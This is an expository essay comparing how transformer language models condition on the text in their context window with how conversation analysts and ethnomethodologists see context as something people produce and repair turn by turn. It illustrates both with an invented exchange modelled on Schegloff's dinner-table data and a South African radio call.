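# Context windows in language models and the context people produce in conversation

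## What are the two meanings of "context"?

The context of a language model is the text the model uses to compute what comes next. In ethnomethodology and conversation analysis, two closely related branches of sociology, context is something people make, show to one another and revise while they talk. We can compare the two meanings using a short exchange. A asks, "Do you know who's coming tonight?" and B says, "Who?" A says, "I've no idea." B says, "Oh. Probably Sam and Priya."

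B understands A's question in two different ways. At first B takes it to mean that A has news to tell, and says "Who?" to invite it, as people say "What?" after "Guess what". When it turns out that A has no news, B reinterprets the question as a request for information and supplies some. B presumably knew the names from the start, but didn't offer them because there is little point in telling people what they seem about to tell you.

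The exchange is invented, but it closely follows a real one from *Presequences and Indirection* (Schegloff, 1988), in which a family is sitting down to dinner. The mother is going to a meeting that evening, and her son Russ has just shown that he knows which one. She asks, "Do you know who's going to that meeting?" Russ says "Who", she says she doesn't know, and he says "Oh" and lists two women by name, some of the teachers, and the counsellors.

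Emanuel Schegloff, one of the founders of conversation analysis, was disputing speech act theory, the philosophical account of what people do by saying things. Under that theory, the mother's question has two readings. Literally, she is asking whether Russ knows, so "yes" or "no" would answer her. Indirectly, she is asking for the names, which is the ordinary reading according to the theory. Russ's first response fits neither. He took the question as a pre-announcement, a turn that leads up to news, and invited her to tell him the news. He tried the supposedly ordinary reading only on his second attempt.

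Schegloff liked such cases because one person interprets the same words twice while nearly everything else stays the same, which he thought was about as close to experimental control as natural talk allows. They are also rare. Schegloff (1992), in *Repair after Next Turn*, had only a handful and asked readers to treat his account of them with special caution. The exchange between A and B therefore helps to draw a distinction, but it doesn't show how often this happens in conversation.

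### Context as the text so far

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are words, parts of words, or sometimes single characters. A token in Anthropic's Claude models is roughly 3.5 English characters, according to the company's *Glossary*, so the whole exchange between A and B is about twenty tokens. To write a reply, the model produces one token, adds it to the text, computes the probabilities again, and repeats. Making the probabilities depend on the text already there is called conditioning.

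The model's weights and its context determine those probabilities. The weights are numbers (billions of them, in a large model) that training adjusts as the model learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of documents. They contain whatever the model has learned about English, dinner parties and the usual reply to "Guess what", and in ordinary use they stay fixed during a conversation. The context is the set of tokens the model currently has as input. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can process at once and, by extension, the tokens currently in it. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, in which an operation called attention combines information from earlier positions in the text.

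Anthropic's *Context windows* describes the standard arrangement for a chatbot built on such a model. The input at each turn is the entire conversation so far plus the user's new message, and the reply then becomes part of the next input. If a model takes B's part, its context at the second turn is A's question, preceded by any instructions from the operator. At the fourth turn, its context also includes "Who?" and "I've no idea." Those extra tokens change the probabilities and may make a list of names a much more likely continuation. A current model might well produce B's last line word for word.

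If a machine has trouble with B's misunderstanding and its correction, the size of the window isn't the reason either, since they take up only about twenty tokens. Anthropic's *Introducing 100K Context Windows* (2023) announced an increase from 9,000 tokens to 100,000, or about 75,000 words, and the company's current documentation gives a maximum of a million tokens.

### Context as something people do

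Ethnomethodology, named by the American sociologist Harold Garfinkel, is the study of the methods people use to make their actions recognisable and orderly to one another. His *Studies in ethnomethodology* (1967) collected the work that established the field. Conversation analysis developed alongside it. Harvey Sacks began lecturing on conversation at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1964 and circulated the lectures privately. According to Heritage's *Conversation Analysis*, fewer than twenty papers in the field had appeared by the time Sacks died in 1975, and by 2020 the yearly output had grown about fortyfold.

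Sacks took Garfinkel's idea that people act by shared methods and looked for those methods in recordings, turn by turn. He distrusted made-up examples because a researcher who invents a conversation can include only what an audience will accept as reasonable. His objection applies to A and B too, which is why they stay close to the dinner table.

Both fields start from indexicality, the way the meaning of an expression or action depends on the occasion of its use. Words such as "I", "here" and "tonight" refer to different people, places and evenings depending on who says them, where and when. Ethnomethodologists extend the point to whole actions. Whitehead's (2024) *Context*, an entry in an encyclopedia of the field, cites Garfinkel's book and Garfinkel and Sacks's (1970) *On formal structures of practical actions* for this. For example, a speaker can use "Do you know who's coming tonight?"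 to promise news, to ask for it or, if the listener is a guest who quarrelled with Sam last week, to warn them that Sam is coming.

An engineer could agree with all of this and reply that it is the reason to give a model more context. The disagreement is about what settles the meaning. Conversation analysts reject the idea that the situation, with its place, people and history, exists first and that a full enough description of it would settle what A's question was doing. Whitehead gives two reasons for this. First, the list of possibly relevant circumstances has no natural end, since it can run from the previous sentence to the national economy. Second, each action changes the situation in which the next one happens, so a description written beforehand is soon out of date.

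For the analyst, then, the context of B's last turn is the understanding of what is going on that A and B have openly worked out so far. "Who?" shows A how B has taken the question. "I've no idea" shows B that this reading was wrong, though A may not have meant it as a correction. "Oh" marks B's realisation, and the names show the new understanding, which A could still reject. Conversation analysts use the word repair for the practices by which people deal with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding, and B's "Oh" and what follows are an example. What A and B did after the first turn changed what that turn counts as having done, although its words stayed the same.

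This is narrower than the everyday sense of context. Schegloff meant the talk just before an utterance and the talk that the utterance leads people to expect. Offices, classrooms and families come into the analysis only once somebody has shown that they matter to the talk. Heritage considers the immediately preceding turn the most fundamental context, and adds that each action both takes its shape from the context and renews it.

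Garfinkel described a common understanding as "an operation rather than a common intersection of overlapping sets". He disputed the idea that people understand each other because their heads hold matching contents, an idea Schegloff later likened to two early computers whose memory drums store identical data. This contrast separates represented context, which is information about a situation that someone can encode and give to a system, from achieved context, which participants produce, display and revise through their actions. The computer scientist Paul Dourish made much the same distinction in 2004 about an earlier generation of software.

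This distinction overlaps with the one between text and everything else, but the two are not the same. *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding* (Durt, 2025) uses "co-text" for the text surrounding a word and "context" for the much wider setting that gives words their meaning, including shared situations, bodily experience and culture. In these terms, a language model has only co-text. In an ordinary text chat, nearly everything two people exchange is also co-text, yet they can still misunderstand each other, notice the problem and correct it.

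*Co-textual dopes* (Pütz, 2025) applies a distinction like Durt's to chatbots and finds a similar complication. Co-text is the machine's input, but it is also the main resource the human uses to make sense of the chat. Pütz also allows that a system can take part passively in establishing the context if the text contains the right cues and the user guides the system. So we can't decide the matter just from the fact that a model gets only text.

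The word "token" can also cause confusion. *Polysemy, pragmatics and puppetry*, a 2026 post, reports a comment by the sociologist Robert Dingwall, who contrasts language as a set of marks that correspond to the world with language as a set of tokens that people use to create that world. Dingwall's tokens are moves that somebody makes, whereas a language model's tokens are units of text.

### Three claims about the difference

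When a language model conditions on the words of a conversation, does it do what A and B do with context, or is something missing? If something is missing, would more text supply it? The extra text could come from a longer window, retrieval, or memory. In retrieval, software searches an outside store and puts the passages it finds into the window. In memory, a system keeps records or summaries of earlier sessions and puts them back into the window later. People who think something is missing tend to conflate three claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

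The most modest claim is that present systems fall short. A system in B's position will miss the trouble, talk past it, or leave the person to sort it out. Pütz and Esposito (2024), in *Performance without understanding*, argue something of this kind about OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, which on their account relies on its human users to repair conversational trouble. This claim is about particular products at a particular date, and a new model can soon make it false. Testing it requires either recordings of people using named systems or controlled tests with people doing the same task for comparison. It also requires a decision about what counts as success. A chatbot that writes "Oh, I see what you meant" has produced the form of a repair, but whether it has repaired anything depends on whether its next answers fit the corrected understanding.

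The claim that no transformer could do better is much stronger, and a collection of failures cannot establish it. Companies tune chatbots partly on human rankings of sample answers. If the rankers prefer confident answers over clarifying questions, the chatbot may learn not to ask, and the fault then lies with the training, not the architecture. To show that transformers as such are limited, someone would have to name a thing that people do with context and work out what computation it requires. They would then have to prove that no transformer performs that computation, whatever its size, training or window, because a single working counterexample would disprove the claim. They would also have to say whether "transformer" means the bare model or the model together with its tools and stored records.

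The difference between these two claims can matter within a single paper. *Conversational Alignment with Artificial Intelligence in Context* (2025) criticises static prompts as poor substitutes for a context that the parties build together as they go. This criticism concerns how people set up models, and it would no longer apply if the prompts stopped being static. The same paper finds a "fundamental tension" between keeping a conversation coherent and avoiding context collapse, in which contexts that should stay separate merge. If the tension holds for any finite window, it is a limit on the architecture. If better training or better selection of text would relieve it, it is a shortcoming of present systems.

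Another view is that stored text is the wrong kind of thing to be context in the sociologists' sense. This is a conceptual claim, so test scores are only indirect evidence for or against it. Durt holds a version of this view. He argues that sensors and motors would not help a language model, because it would receive their readings as more data related to other data, or more co-text. But he thinks co-text can make up for a great deal of missing context, since its patterns come from people using language in real situations. He therefore expects models to do well, though he denies that they understand. *Large Models of What?* (2024) makes a related argument based on enactivism, a school of thought that ties the mind to the activity of living bodies, and warns against mistaking an engineering achievement for mastery of human language.

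A claim like this needs an argument about what context is. If sensor readings are only more data, its defenders should explain why the signals from a person's eyes and ears are not. They also have to compare what people do with the words of a conversation with what a running model does with them, since a transcript lying in a drawer isn't achieved context for people either. A system that handled B's side of every such exchange as well as people do would refute the claim about present systems. If that system was a transformer, it would also make the claim about transformers very hard to maintain. The conceptual claim could still be true. Some will see that as a weakness, and to answer them, its defenders have to explain what difference the claim's truth would make to the people talking to such a system.

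## How does a language model use the text that comes before?

A language model gives a probability to a whole sequence of tokens by multiplying the probabilities of the single tokens, each conditioned on all the tokens before it:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Here w₁ is the first token, w₂ is the second, and the upright bar means "given". The formula is the chain rule of probability, which holds for sequences of any kind. The hard part is estimating the factors on the right. To reply to someone, the model needs only the factors for the new tokens. Suppose A has asked "Do you know who's coming tonight?" and the model gives "Who" a probability of 0.3 as the next token. With "Who" added to the sequence, it gives "?" a probability of 0.9. The probability that the reply starts with "Who?" is 0.3 × 0.9, or 0.27.

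Older language models called n-grams predict each word from only the few words before it. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, contrast them with transformers, which can use the whole context window. In a transformer, how much each earlier token counts depends largely on attention.

### One step of attention

A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds information about the token's position. Each layer in a stack then updates the vector at every position. These vectors are the model's internal states. Most of the computation handles each position separately, and only attention brings in information from other positions.

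At each position, the model multiplies the vector by three tables of numbers that it learned in training to produce a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query at the current position with the keys at earlier positions, which determines how much it takes from the value at each of them.

For simplicity, this example treats the sequence up to "coming" in A's question as just "who", "'s" and "coming". The model computes the dot product of the query at "coming" with each of the three keys by multiplying the vectors number by number and adding up the results. The better a key matches the query, the larger the dot product. The model then divides each dot product by the square root of the number of entries in each key vector. That number was 64 in the original 2017 transformer, so the divisor is 8, and dot products of 16, 0 and 8 would become scaled scores of 2, 0 and 1.

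The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 7.39, 1 and 2.72, and divides each result by their total, 11.11. The resulting weights are about 0.67 for "who", 0.09 for "'s" and 0.24 for "coming" itself. Without the scaling, "who" would have received more than 99.9 per cent of the weight. Jurafsky and Martin say the scores are scaled because very large ones cause numerical problems and make training harder.

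The last step is a weighted sum of the values. If the values are (1, 0) for "who", (0, 1) for "'s" and (1, 1) for "coming", the sum is (0.91, 0.33). The model multiplies this sum by another learned table and adds the result to the vector at "coming", which now carries some information about "who". *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) points out that a high weight doesn't guarantee influence, because the contribution also depends on the value. If the value for "who" were (0, 0), "who" would add nothing to the sum despite its weight of 0.67.

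Engineers call these numbers attention weights, which are easy to confuse with the model's weights. The learned tables are part of the model's weights, but the model computes the attention weights from the text, and does so again at every position.

A model repeats all of this many times. Each layer has several attention heads, which are copies of the operation with their own tables, so different heads can pick up different relationships. The 2017 transformer had eight heads per layer, vectors of 512 numbers, and a separate encoder for the input text. Most chatbots today are decoder-only, meaning they use only the half of that design that generates text. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers with 128 heads each, and vectors of 16,384 numbers. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to score every token in its vocabulary, and another softmax turns the scores into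 probabilities for the next token.

### The causal mask and the cache

The full question continues with "tonight", but "coming" could not have used that word because it appears later. The model computes scores for all pairs of positions at once, then sets the score to minus infinity wherever the key comes later than the query. Softmax turns minus infinity into a weight of zero. This is the causal mask, and it is needed for training. The model learns by predicting every token of a text from the ones before it, at all positions in parallel, which would be trivial if it could attend to the token it was predicting.

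Adding text therefore never changes the keys and values at earlier positions, so software can store them in a KV cache (for "key" and "value"). For each new token, the model computes only the new query, key and value in every head, and gets the earlier keys and values from the cache. The cache saves time but adds no information, since processing the whole text again would give the same result apart from rounding.

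Long texts still take a lot of computation, because the number of query-key pairs grows with the square of the length. A million tokens produce about 500 billion pairs in each head of each layer. Some recent models therefore no longer keep a separate key and value for every token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that has a million-token window. Some of its layers merge the cached keys and values of every few tokens into one entry, and each position then attends to only a limited number of those entries. *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* (2026) explains that other layers merge much longer stretches but attend to all the merged entries. According to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), 21 layers in the DeepSeek-V4-Flash version select up to 512 entries, and 20 layers use a cache compressed 128 to 1. At that ratio, a million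 tokens are reduced to about 7,800 entries.

The input to such a model is an ordinary sequence of tokens, but the model's stored record of it is partly a summary. *Adapting Tree-Structured Speculative Decoding to DeepSeek-V4 for Efficient Inference* (2026) describes this as a difference between the logical history and the physical history. The compression probably makes little difference to a twenty-token exchange between A and B, since the model also keeps recent tokens in a sliding window. If A had asked the question a hundred thousand tokens earlier, the model could use it only through merged entries, and in about half the layers it would also have to select the right entries.

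### How a chat becomes one sequence

A language model receives the separate messages of a chat as a single sequence. OpenAI documents one way to build this sequence, the harmony format for its gpt-oss models. Every message starts with a special token, followed by a role, another special token, the text and a token that closes the message. The five roles are "system" for general information such as the date, "developer" for the operator's instructions, "user" and "assistant" for the two sides of the chat, and "tool" for the results of tools such as a weather lookup.

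If the model plays B, the sequence starts with the system message and the operator's instructions, followed by A's question as a user message. The software then opens an assistant message, and the model continues it, perhaps with "Who?" and a token that makes the software stop generating. When A says "I've no idea", the software adds that as another user message and opens another assistant message. The software can run the whole sequence through the model again or use the cache for the part that hasn't changed.

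The gpt-oss models also write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI advises developers to keep this text while the model is still using tools, but to drop it from later inputs once the model has given its final answer. For example, before replying "Who?", the model might write that A probably has some news. At the next turn, the sequence would still include "Who?" but not that reasoning, so the model would have to work out from the conversation why it had asked.

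Each turn adds tokens and new internal states, but the weights normally stay fixed. A company can later train on stored chats, but that is a separate process that produces a new version of the model.

The new internal states can be very different from earlier ones, even for the same words. Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with Gemma 3, one of Google's open models, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026). They fitted a simple classifier that used the model's internal states to tell factual from non-factual answers to yes/no questions. Then they put whole conversations into the context window and asked more questions. In one conversation, the assistant talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. Afterwards the classifier still worked for basic science questions, but for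 questions about chakras it labelled factual answers as non-factual and non-factual answers as factual. The model's accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 77.8 per cent to zero, while on general questions it fell only from 99 to 95 per cent.

The researchers had inserted the chakra conversation with the assistant's lines marked as Gemma's own, though Gemma hadn't written them. In a separate test with a conversation about consciousness, they got similar results whether they replayed an old transcript or had Gemma write the replies itself. The effect was much weaker when the text was clearly a story. Lampinen and colleagues think the model is playing whatever role the conversation suggests, and they don't claim that its beliefs change. They tried only a few conversations and didn't establish the mechanism.

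### Learning without changing the weights

A model can also pick up a new task from a few examples in its context window. Researchers call this in-context learning, a term Brown and colleagues introduced in their 2020 paper on OpenAI's GPT-3. Jurafsky and Martin use the term broadly, for any improvement in a model's predictions that comes from the context with no change to the weights. In this sense, a model is also learning in context if "I've no idea" makes it more likely to list some names.

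Nobody knows for certain how a language model uses earlier text. The best-known account involves induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If "Priya Raman" appears early in a chat and "Priya" appears again later, an induction head makes "Raman" more likely as the next token. First, another attention head in an earlier layer adds to the model's state at "Raman" the information that the previous token was "Priya". When the model reaches the second "Priya", the induction head uses this information to locate "Raman" and raise its probability.

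*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) studies how induction heads form during training. In its simplified setting, the time they took to form grew with the square of the input length. There is also some causal evidence that these heads matter in larger models. Jurafsky and Martin describe an experiment in which Crosbie and Shutova identified the heads that behaved most like induction heads on random sequences and set their output to zero. The models then became much worse at learning from examples.

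Learning a task takes much more than copying a name, so Olsson and colleagues proposed in 2022 that some heads complete patterns more loosely, matching tokens that are only similar in meaning. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) extends the idea to operations. It tests this on off-by-one addition, where the expected answer to every sum is one too high. The proposed mechanism has the same structure as an induction head, but it carries forward an operation, such as "add one", instead of a token.

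Other work looks for the task itself in the model's internal states. Todd and colleagues (2024) gave models examples of a task, such as finding antonyms, and combined the output of certain attention heads into a single vector, called a function vector. When they inserted this vector into a prompt without examples, the model could still produce antonyms. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the heads behind these vectors with induction heads in twelve models and found that the function-vector heads mattered more for learning from examples, especially in larger models. But *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* reports that some of the candidate heads make the correct answer less likely. One group of heads had this effect on one task but helped the model find correct antonyms.

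*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) also cites two accounts that are more abstract. One treats in-context learning as implicit Bayesian inference, in which the examples serve as evidence about what kind of text this is. The other treats it as gradient descent, the usual training method, carried out within the model's internal states while the stored weights stay the same. These accounts may be compatible, since they describe the process at different levels. But much of the evidence comes from small models or from tasks like antonyms and odd sums, and it's hard to say how far it applies to working out what someone meant by a question.

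### Can the model reinterpret A's question?

Suppose an ordinary decoder-only transformer is playing B and has reached its second turn. The sequence so far contains A's question, B's "Who?" and A's "I've no idea." The model computed its internal states at A's question before B said "Who?", and the causal mask prevents later text from changing them. Running the whole sequence again would produce the same states, because the mask applies on the second run too. If those states favoured the reading in which A has news to tell, they still favour it after A has said "I've no idea."

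The model can form a new reading of A's question only at later positions, such as "idea" or the start of the reply. There, attention can combine information from the question with information from "I've no idea", and the resulting state may represent the question as a request for names.

Jurafsky and Martin give the example "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too", which could end with "tired" or "wide". When the model processes "it", the preceding text doesn't show whether the word refers to the chicken or the road. The model's state at "it" may reflect both possibilities. That state doesn't change when the last word arrives, so the model has to connect "it" with the chicken or the road at a later position.

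This would leave the model stuck with its first interpretation only if the early states contained nothing else, or if later positions couldn't use them in any other way.

The early states can contain more than one reading of a sentence. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, studied garden-path sentences, which lead readers to expect one structure and then turn out to have another. In "After the politician signed the bill", the bill seems to be what the politician signed, but if the next word is "was", the bill becomes the subject of a new clause. Hanna and Mueller looked for components of the internal states that corresponded to each reading. In the small model Pythia-70m, components for both readings were active at once, so the less likely reading was present before any correction.

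Hanna and Mueller also tested whether models understand the sentence correctly once it is complete. In "The boy fed the chicken smiled", somebody fed the chicken to the boy, so the answer to "Did the boy feed the chicken?" is no. Gemma-2-2b, a larger model though still small by current standards, answered 83.3 per cent of these questions correctly for one type of sentence and 70.9 per cent for another, where guessing would give 50. But it hardly used the grammatical components that had mattered while it was processing the sentence, and they didn't find new grammatical ones either. Many of the most influential components just favoured "yes" or "no". A model can apparently answer correctly without going back over the grammar, though they couldn't rule out that it does so somewhere, because their method captured only part of the computation.

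*Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) finds traces of the rejected reading in states that the model computed before the sentence became clear, and these can influence later text. Later states can encode the corrected reading. According to the paper, which states the model uses "cannot be decided from the architecture alone". People also hold on to first readings. Hanna and Mueller cite a 2001 study in which people often answered yes to questions like the one about the boy and the chicken.

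*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that later positions can retrieve old information for a new purpose. The researchers gave Llama-3-70B short stories in which, for example, Bob fills one container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee, then asked what one of the characters believed was in a container. The question came after the story, so it couldn't affect how the model processed the story.

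The researchers paired a story that mentioned beer and then coffee, where the correct answer was coffee, with one where the correct answer was tea, the first drink mentioned. They copied the model's internal state at the last token of the tea story into the coffee story. When they did this in the late layers, the answer changed to tea, as expected. When they did it in the middle layers, the answer changed to beer, which was wrong for both stories. The copied state from the middle layers must therefore have contained something like "the drink that came first", which the model used to find the first drink in the coffee story. The stories followed a fixed template in which nobody misunderstands a question and has to think again, and the researchers analysed only cases that the model had answered correctly. Still, the experiment shows a later position using an earlier one to answer a question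 that the model had not yet seen when it processed the earlier one.

*Masking in Multi-hop QA* (2025) says that the causal mask hurts performance on complex tasks where the model needs to represent each part of a text in light of the rest. A simple remedy is to give the model the same text twice, so that every token in the second copy can draw on the whole of the first. *PARTREP* (2026) notes that this improves accuracy but doubles the length of the input, and proposes repeating only the most important tokens. *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (2026) found that further copies kept helping on tasks where the model labels each token. In the conversation with A, the model could repeat the question in its reasoning after "I've no idea". The states at the repeated words would then reflect A's answer.

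Designers can also relax the mask. *Segment-Based Attention Masking for GPTs* (2024) proposes letting tokens in a block of the prompt use later tokens in the same block. That wouldn't help with A's question, since "I've no idea" arrives in a later block. Masked diffusion language models generate text by filling in blanks, and a position can use text on both sides of it, as *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes. Such a model could compute a new state at A's question itself.

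This wouldn't obviously bring the model closer to what B does. B can't take back "Who?", and A has already heard it. B's reinterpretation changes what the question counts as for the rest of the conversation, which a decoder-only transformer computes at later positions, where the correction is available. To show that the causal mask prevents this reinterpretation, someone would have to identify information that B needs for it and that those positions can't recover.

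## How do people in conversation produce context?

Conversation analysts Charles Goodwin and John Heritage (1990) use the term "bucket" theory of context for the view that the situation comes first and settles what people's words and actions mean. The situation is the bucket, and whatever people say goes into it.

Goodwin and Heritage reject the theory and credit Garfinkel with abandoning it. Garfinkel was arguing against Talcott Parsons, the Harvard sociologist whose approach dominated the field at the time. Parsons explained people's actions by the values they absorb from their culture. He thought people understand each other because they already share a language and its symbols, and coordinate because they follow the same norms. That left little reason to look closely at what happens when people meet. Garfinkel criticised this view at length in his dissertation, which Parsons supervised.

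He complained that a shared word or norm doesn't settle anything until somebody works out what it means on a particular occasion. He drew on the philosopher Alfred Schutz, who thought mutual understanding comes "without guarantees". People assume they see a situation in much the same way, and find out as they go along whether they do.

For Garfinkel, the setting gives an action its sense, and the action in turn maintains the setting, adjusts it or changes it into a different one. In a 1984 book on Garfinkel, Heritage called actions context-shaped, because nobody can properly understand them without what came before, and context-renewing, because they become part of what people use to understand the next action. "Renewing" here includes keeping the context as it is. A teacher keeps a lesson going by asking the class a question, and suspends it, at least for a moment, by saying "Look, it's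 snowing."

In *Rethinking context* (1992), Goodwin and Duranti borrow an example from the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, in which a blind man walks down a street with a stick. To explain how he finds his way, we need to consider the man, the stick and the street. When he sits down to eat lunch, the stick is no longer part of the context, even if it is still lying next to him. Goodwin and Duranti point out that conversation is more complicated, because the man doesn't change the city by walking through it. In a conversation, each person's surroundings consist largely of the other person, who also has plans, and every turn changes what the next speaker has to deal with.

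### Reflexivity

Garfinkel called this two-way relation reflexivity. He meant that what people do to make a situation recognisable is itself part of the situation, not that people are reflecting on themselves, as the word usually suggests.

*La question du contexte en ethnométhodologie et en analyse conversationnelle* (Mondada, 2006) recounts one of Garfinkel's own studies, in which assistants used a psychiatric clinic's files to code patients' paths through the clinic. To follow their written instructions, the assistants also had to use what they had picked up about how the clinic ordinarily worked. The staff had compiled the files for the clinic's purposes, not to answer the researchers' questions. Garfinkel concluded that the records belonged to the social order they described. For example, a note on why the clinic turned somebody away describes the clinic's work and is also part of that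 work.

B's "Who?" in the exchange about tonight's guests also both depends on context and creates it. It makes sense as an invitation to tell the news because A seems to be leading up to some. It also helps create the expectation of news, since A now has to either tell it or show that there isn't any.

The action and the situation can depend on each other without circularity because the turns come one after another. B relies on a situation that A has begun to set up, and A can then reject B's understanding of it.

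### How one turn leads to the next

Sacks and Schegloff's basic unit for studying how people produce context in conversation is the adjacency pair, two actions by different speakers in which the first makes the second expected. When one person greets another or asks a question, the other is expected to return the greeting or answer the question at the first opportunity.

This is a claim about what people expect of each other, not about how often replies occur. Suppose nine greetings out of ten get a reply. When the tenth doesn't, the person who gave it may try again, or wonder whether the other person is deaf, distracted or offended. Schegloff called such a reply "noticeably absent". If B had said nothing after A's question, B would also have failed to sing, stand up and do any number of other things, but only the missing response would have counted as an event. This depends on what ethnomethodologists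 call accountability: others can recognise an action for what it is, and can ask for an explanation if the action or its absence is out of place.

Many turns call for a less specific response than the second half of a pair. "Mm-hm", for example, usually shows that the listener thinks the other person hasn't finished, and it lets them continue but doesn't require them to. Heritage and Goodwin argue that the same reasoning still applies, because each turn responds to the one before and opens up some possibilities for the next.

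B's response has to fit A's question, so it almost inevitably shows what B took the question to be. Conversation analysts call this a display of understanding. By replying "Who?", for example, B shows that B thinks A has some news, without having to say so.

A's next turn can then confirm or correct that understanding. "Sam and Priya" would have confirmed that A had news, without anybody mentioning it. "No, I'm asking you" would have corrected B openly. A's actual reply, "I've no idea", is less direct. It answers "Who?", but someone about to announce the guests wouldn't say it, so B reconsiders the first turn.

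Later talk can also change what a silence counts as. When a speaker reaches a point where their turn could be complete and nobody else speaks, the silence is at first a gap between turns, which someone else could fill. If the original speaker then adds a few more words, the same silence becomes a pause within that speaker's turn.

To find out how B understood the question, an analyst can look at what B said next, which is the same evidence A had. Goodwin and Duranti see this as an advantage over interviews, in which researchers depend on what people later say they meant.

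A display of understanding can be mistaken or insincere, though. Someone who says "mm-hm" may have stopped following two minutes ago. If A goes on without objecting, B's understanding may only have been good enough for the moment, or A may have decided that correcting it wasn't worth the trouble. People generally carry on as long as they see no sign of misunderstanding. This gives them an understanding they can act on together, but it may turn out later that each went away with a different idea of what had happened.

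### Where repair happens

Conversation has regular places where people can repair trouble. *Third turn repair*, a paper from Schegloff's archive, lists them by who starts the repair. Speakers can start repairing their own turn before it is finished or just after it could have ended. When the other person starts the repair, they almost always do so in the next turn. The first speaker has another chance in the turn after that.

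A could correct the question while asking it, as in "Do you know who's coming on Fri— tonight?" A could also finish the question and add "Tomorrow, I mean" before B speaks. B could ask "Coming where?" in the next turn. Or B could say "Who?", showing that B has misunderstood the question, and A could answer "No, I'm asking you." Schegloff calls this answer third position repair. A can't make this repair until B responds, because A doesn't yet know that anything has gone wrong.

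Speakers get the first two opportunities to repair their own talk. According to the abstracts in *All Files and Abstracts*, Schegloff, Gail Jefferson and Sacks reported in 1977 that people repair their own talk much more often than others repair it for them, and attributed this to how repair is organised.

In the exchange between A and B, the repair comes even later, in the fourth turn. In the title of his 1992 paper, Schegloff called repair after the next turn the last defence of intersubjectivity that the structure of conversation provides. By intersubjectivity he meant that people maintain a shared understanding of the world, including the conversation itself. He claimed that the arrangement that lets people routinely show their understanding also lets them notice when that understanding has broken down.

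If people don't fix the trouble in any of these places, they may still deal with it later. *Addressing a Source of Trouble Outside of the Repair Space* (Ekberg, 2012) examines one such case but describes them as rare. A misunderstanding that nobody notices in the next few turns usually has no regular place to come up again.

### A call to a radio station

So far, the context has mostly been the last few turns. Whitehead uses a 2008 call to a South African talk radio programme to show how the same methods can produce a larger setting.

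The host, Clinton, gives the time, names the two stations that carry the programme, says the lines are open until four o'clock, and reads out the phone numbers. Then he introduces Joe from Benoni and asks how he is. These are all things a radio host does, and by doing them Clinton takes the part of the host. Joe takes the part of the caller by replying "Yeah, good morning". Neither has to say that they will proceed this way.

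Then Joe remarks that it's a cold winter morning, Clinton agrees that it's freezing, and Joe agrees in turn. For these three short turns, they talk about the weather like any two people who have run into each other. The setting hasn't changed, since the microphones are still on and the programme is still going out, but Whitehead argues that they have moved from a radio call into ordinary conversation.

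Joe brings them back with "look", which marks what follows as separate from the weather. He mentions that the deputy president has been talking about the skills shortage. He brings this national matter from outside the studio into the call as something he and Clinton both know about. After a second's silence, Clinton says "Mm hm?", which invites Joe to go on.

Joe then says that the government, led by the African National Congress, has made "a helluva mess", and adds "hey?" to ask for agreement. After a silence of 0.4 seconds, he says there's no doubt about it. After another silence, of 0.8 seconds, he says, "I'm not a white person, I'm a Black person."

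Nobody had mentioned race until then. In Whitehead's analysis, Joe is dealing with the missing agreement. Listeners might associate complaints about the ANC government with white people, and dismiss one as racially motivated if they thought a white person was making it. Joe tries to rule out that reason for dismissing his complaint by saying that he is Black. This also changes the context of his earlier complaint, which turns out to have been open to this suspicion all along.

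Whitehead says only that the silences may be evidence of disagreement. A radio host might also keep quiet because it's the caller's turn to talk. But the analysis doesn't depend on knowing what Clinton thought, because Joe treats the silence as a problem. He first repeats his claim more strongly, then answers an objection nobody has made. The extract ends there, so it shows how Joe took Clinton's silence but not whether Clinton had been thinking about race at all.

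The programme, the ANC and South Africa's racial history all existed before Joe picked up the phone. A defender of the bucket theory could point this out, and Whitehead doesn't deny it. But these things existed throughout the call, while their part in it changed from one turn to the next. The bucket theory would have to explain when the programme stops mattering and the weather starts to matter, or why race comes up after the second silence and not at "good morning". Whitehead explains these changes by what Joe and Clinton do.

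### Which facts about the situation count?

From the beginning of the call, Joe was Black, of a certain age, and phoning from Benoni. Most such facts never come up in a conversation, so an analyst needs a reason for choosing one over the others.

A description of the setting or the speakers can be true without being relevant to the analysis of a conversation. Schegloff observed in *In another context* (1992) that a conversation in a courtroom may also be taking place in a north-facing room. In *Whose text?* (1997), he made the same point about his wife, who is a woman but also a Californian, Jewish, a mediator and a former weaver. He proposed two tests for deciding which of these facts belong in the analysis.

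The first test is relevance to the participants. The analyst has to show, from what people say and do, that they are treating the fact as relevant at that moment. They don't have to mention the fact or be aware that they are treating it as relevant. If two people use words such as "bacteremia" with each other, their choice of words shows that they are talking as medical people, so the analyst doesn't need to rely on the setting. Asking them afterwards wouldn't settle the matter because, as Mondada points out, people in an interview are doing something new, such as explaining or justifying themselves.

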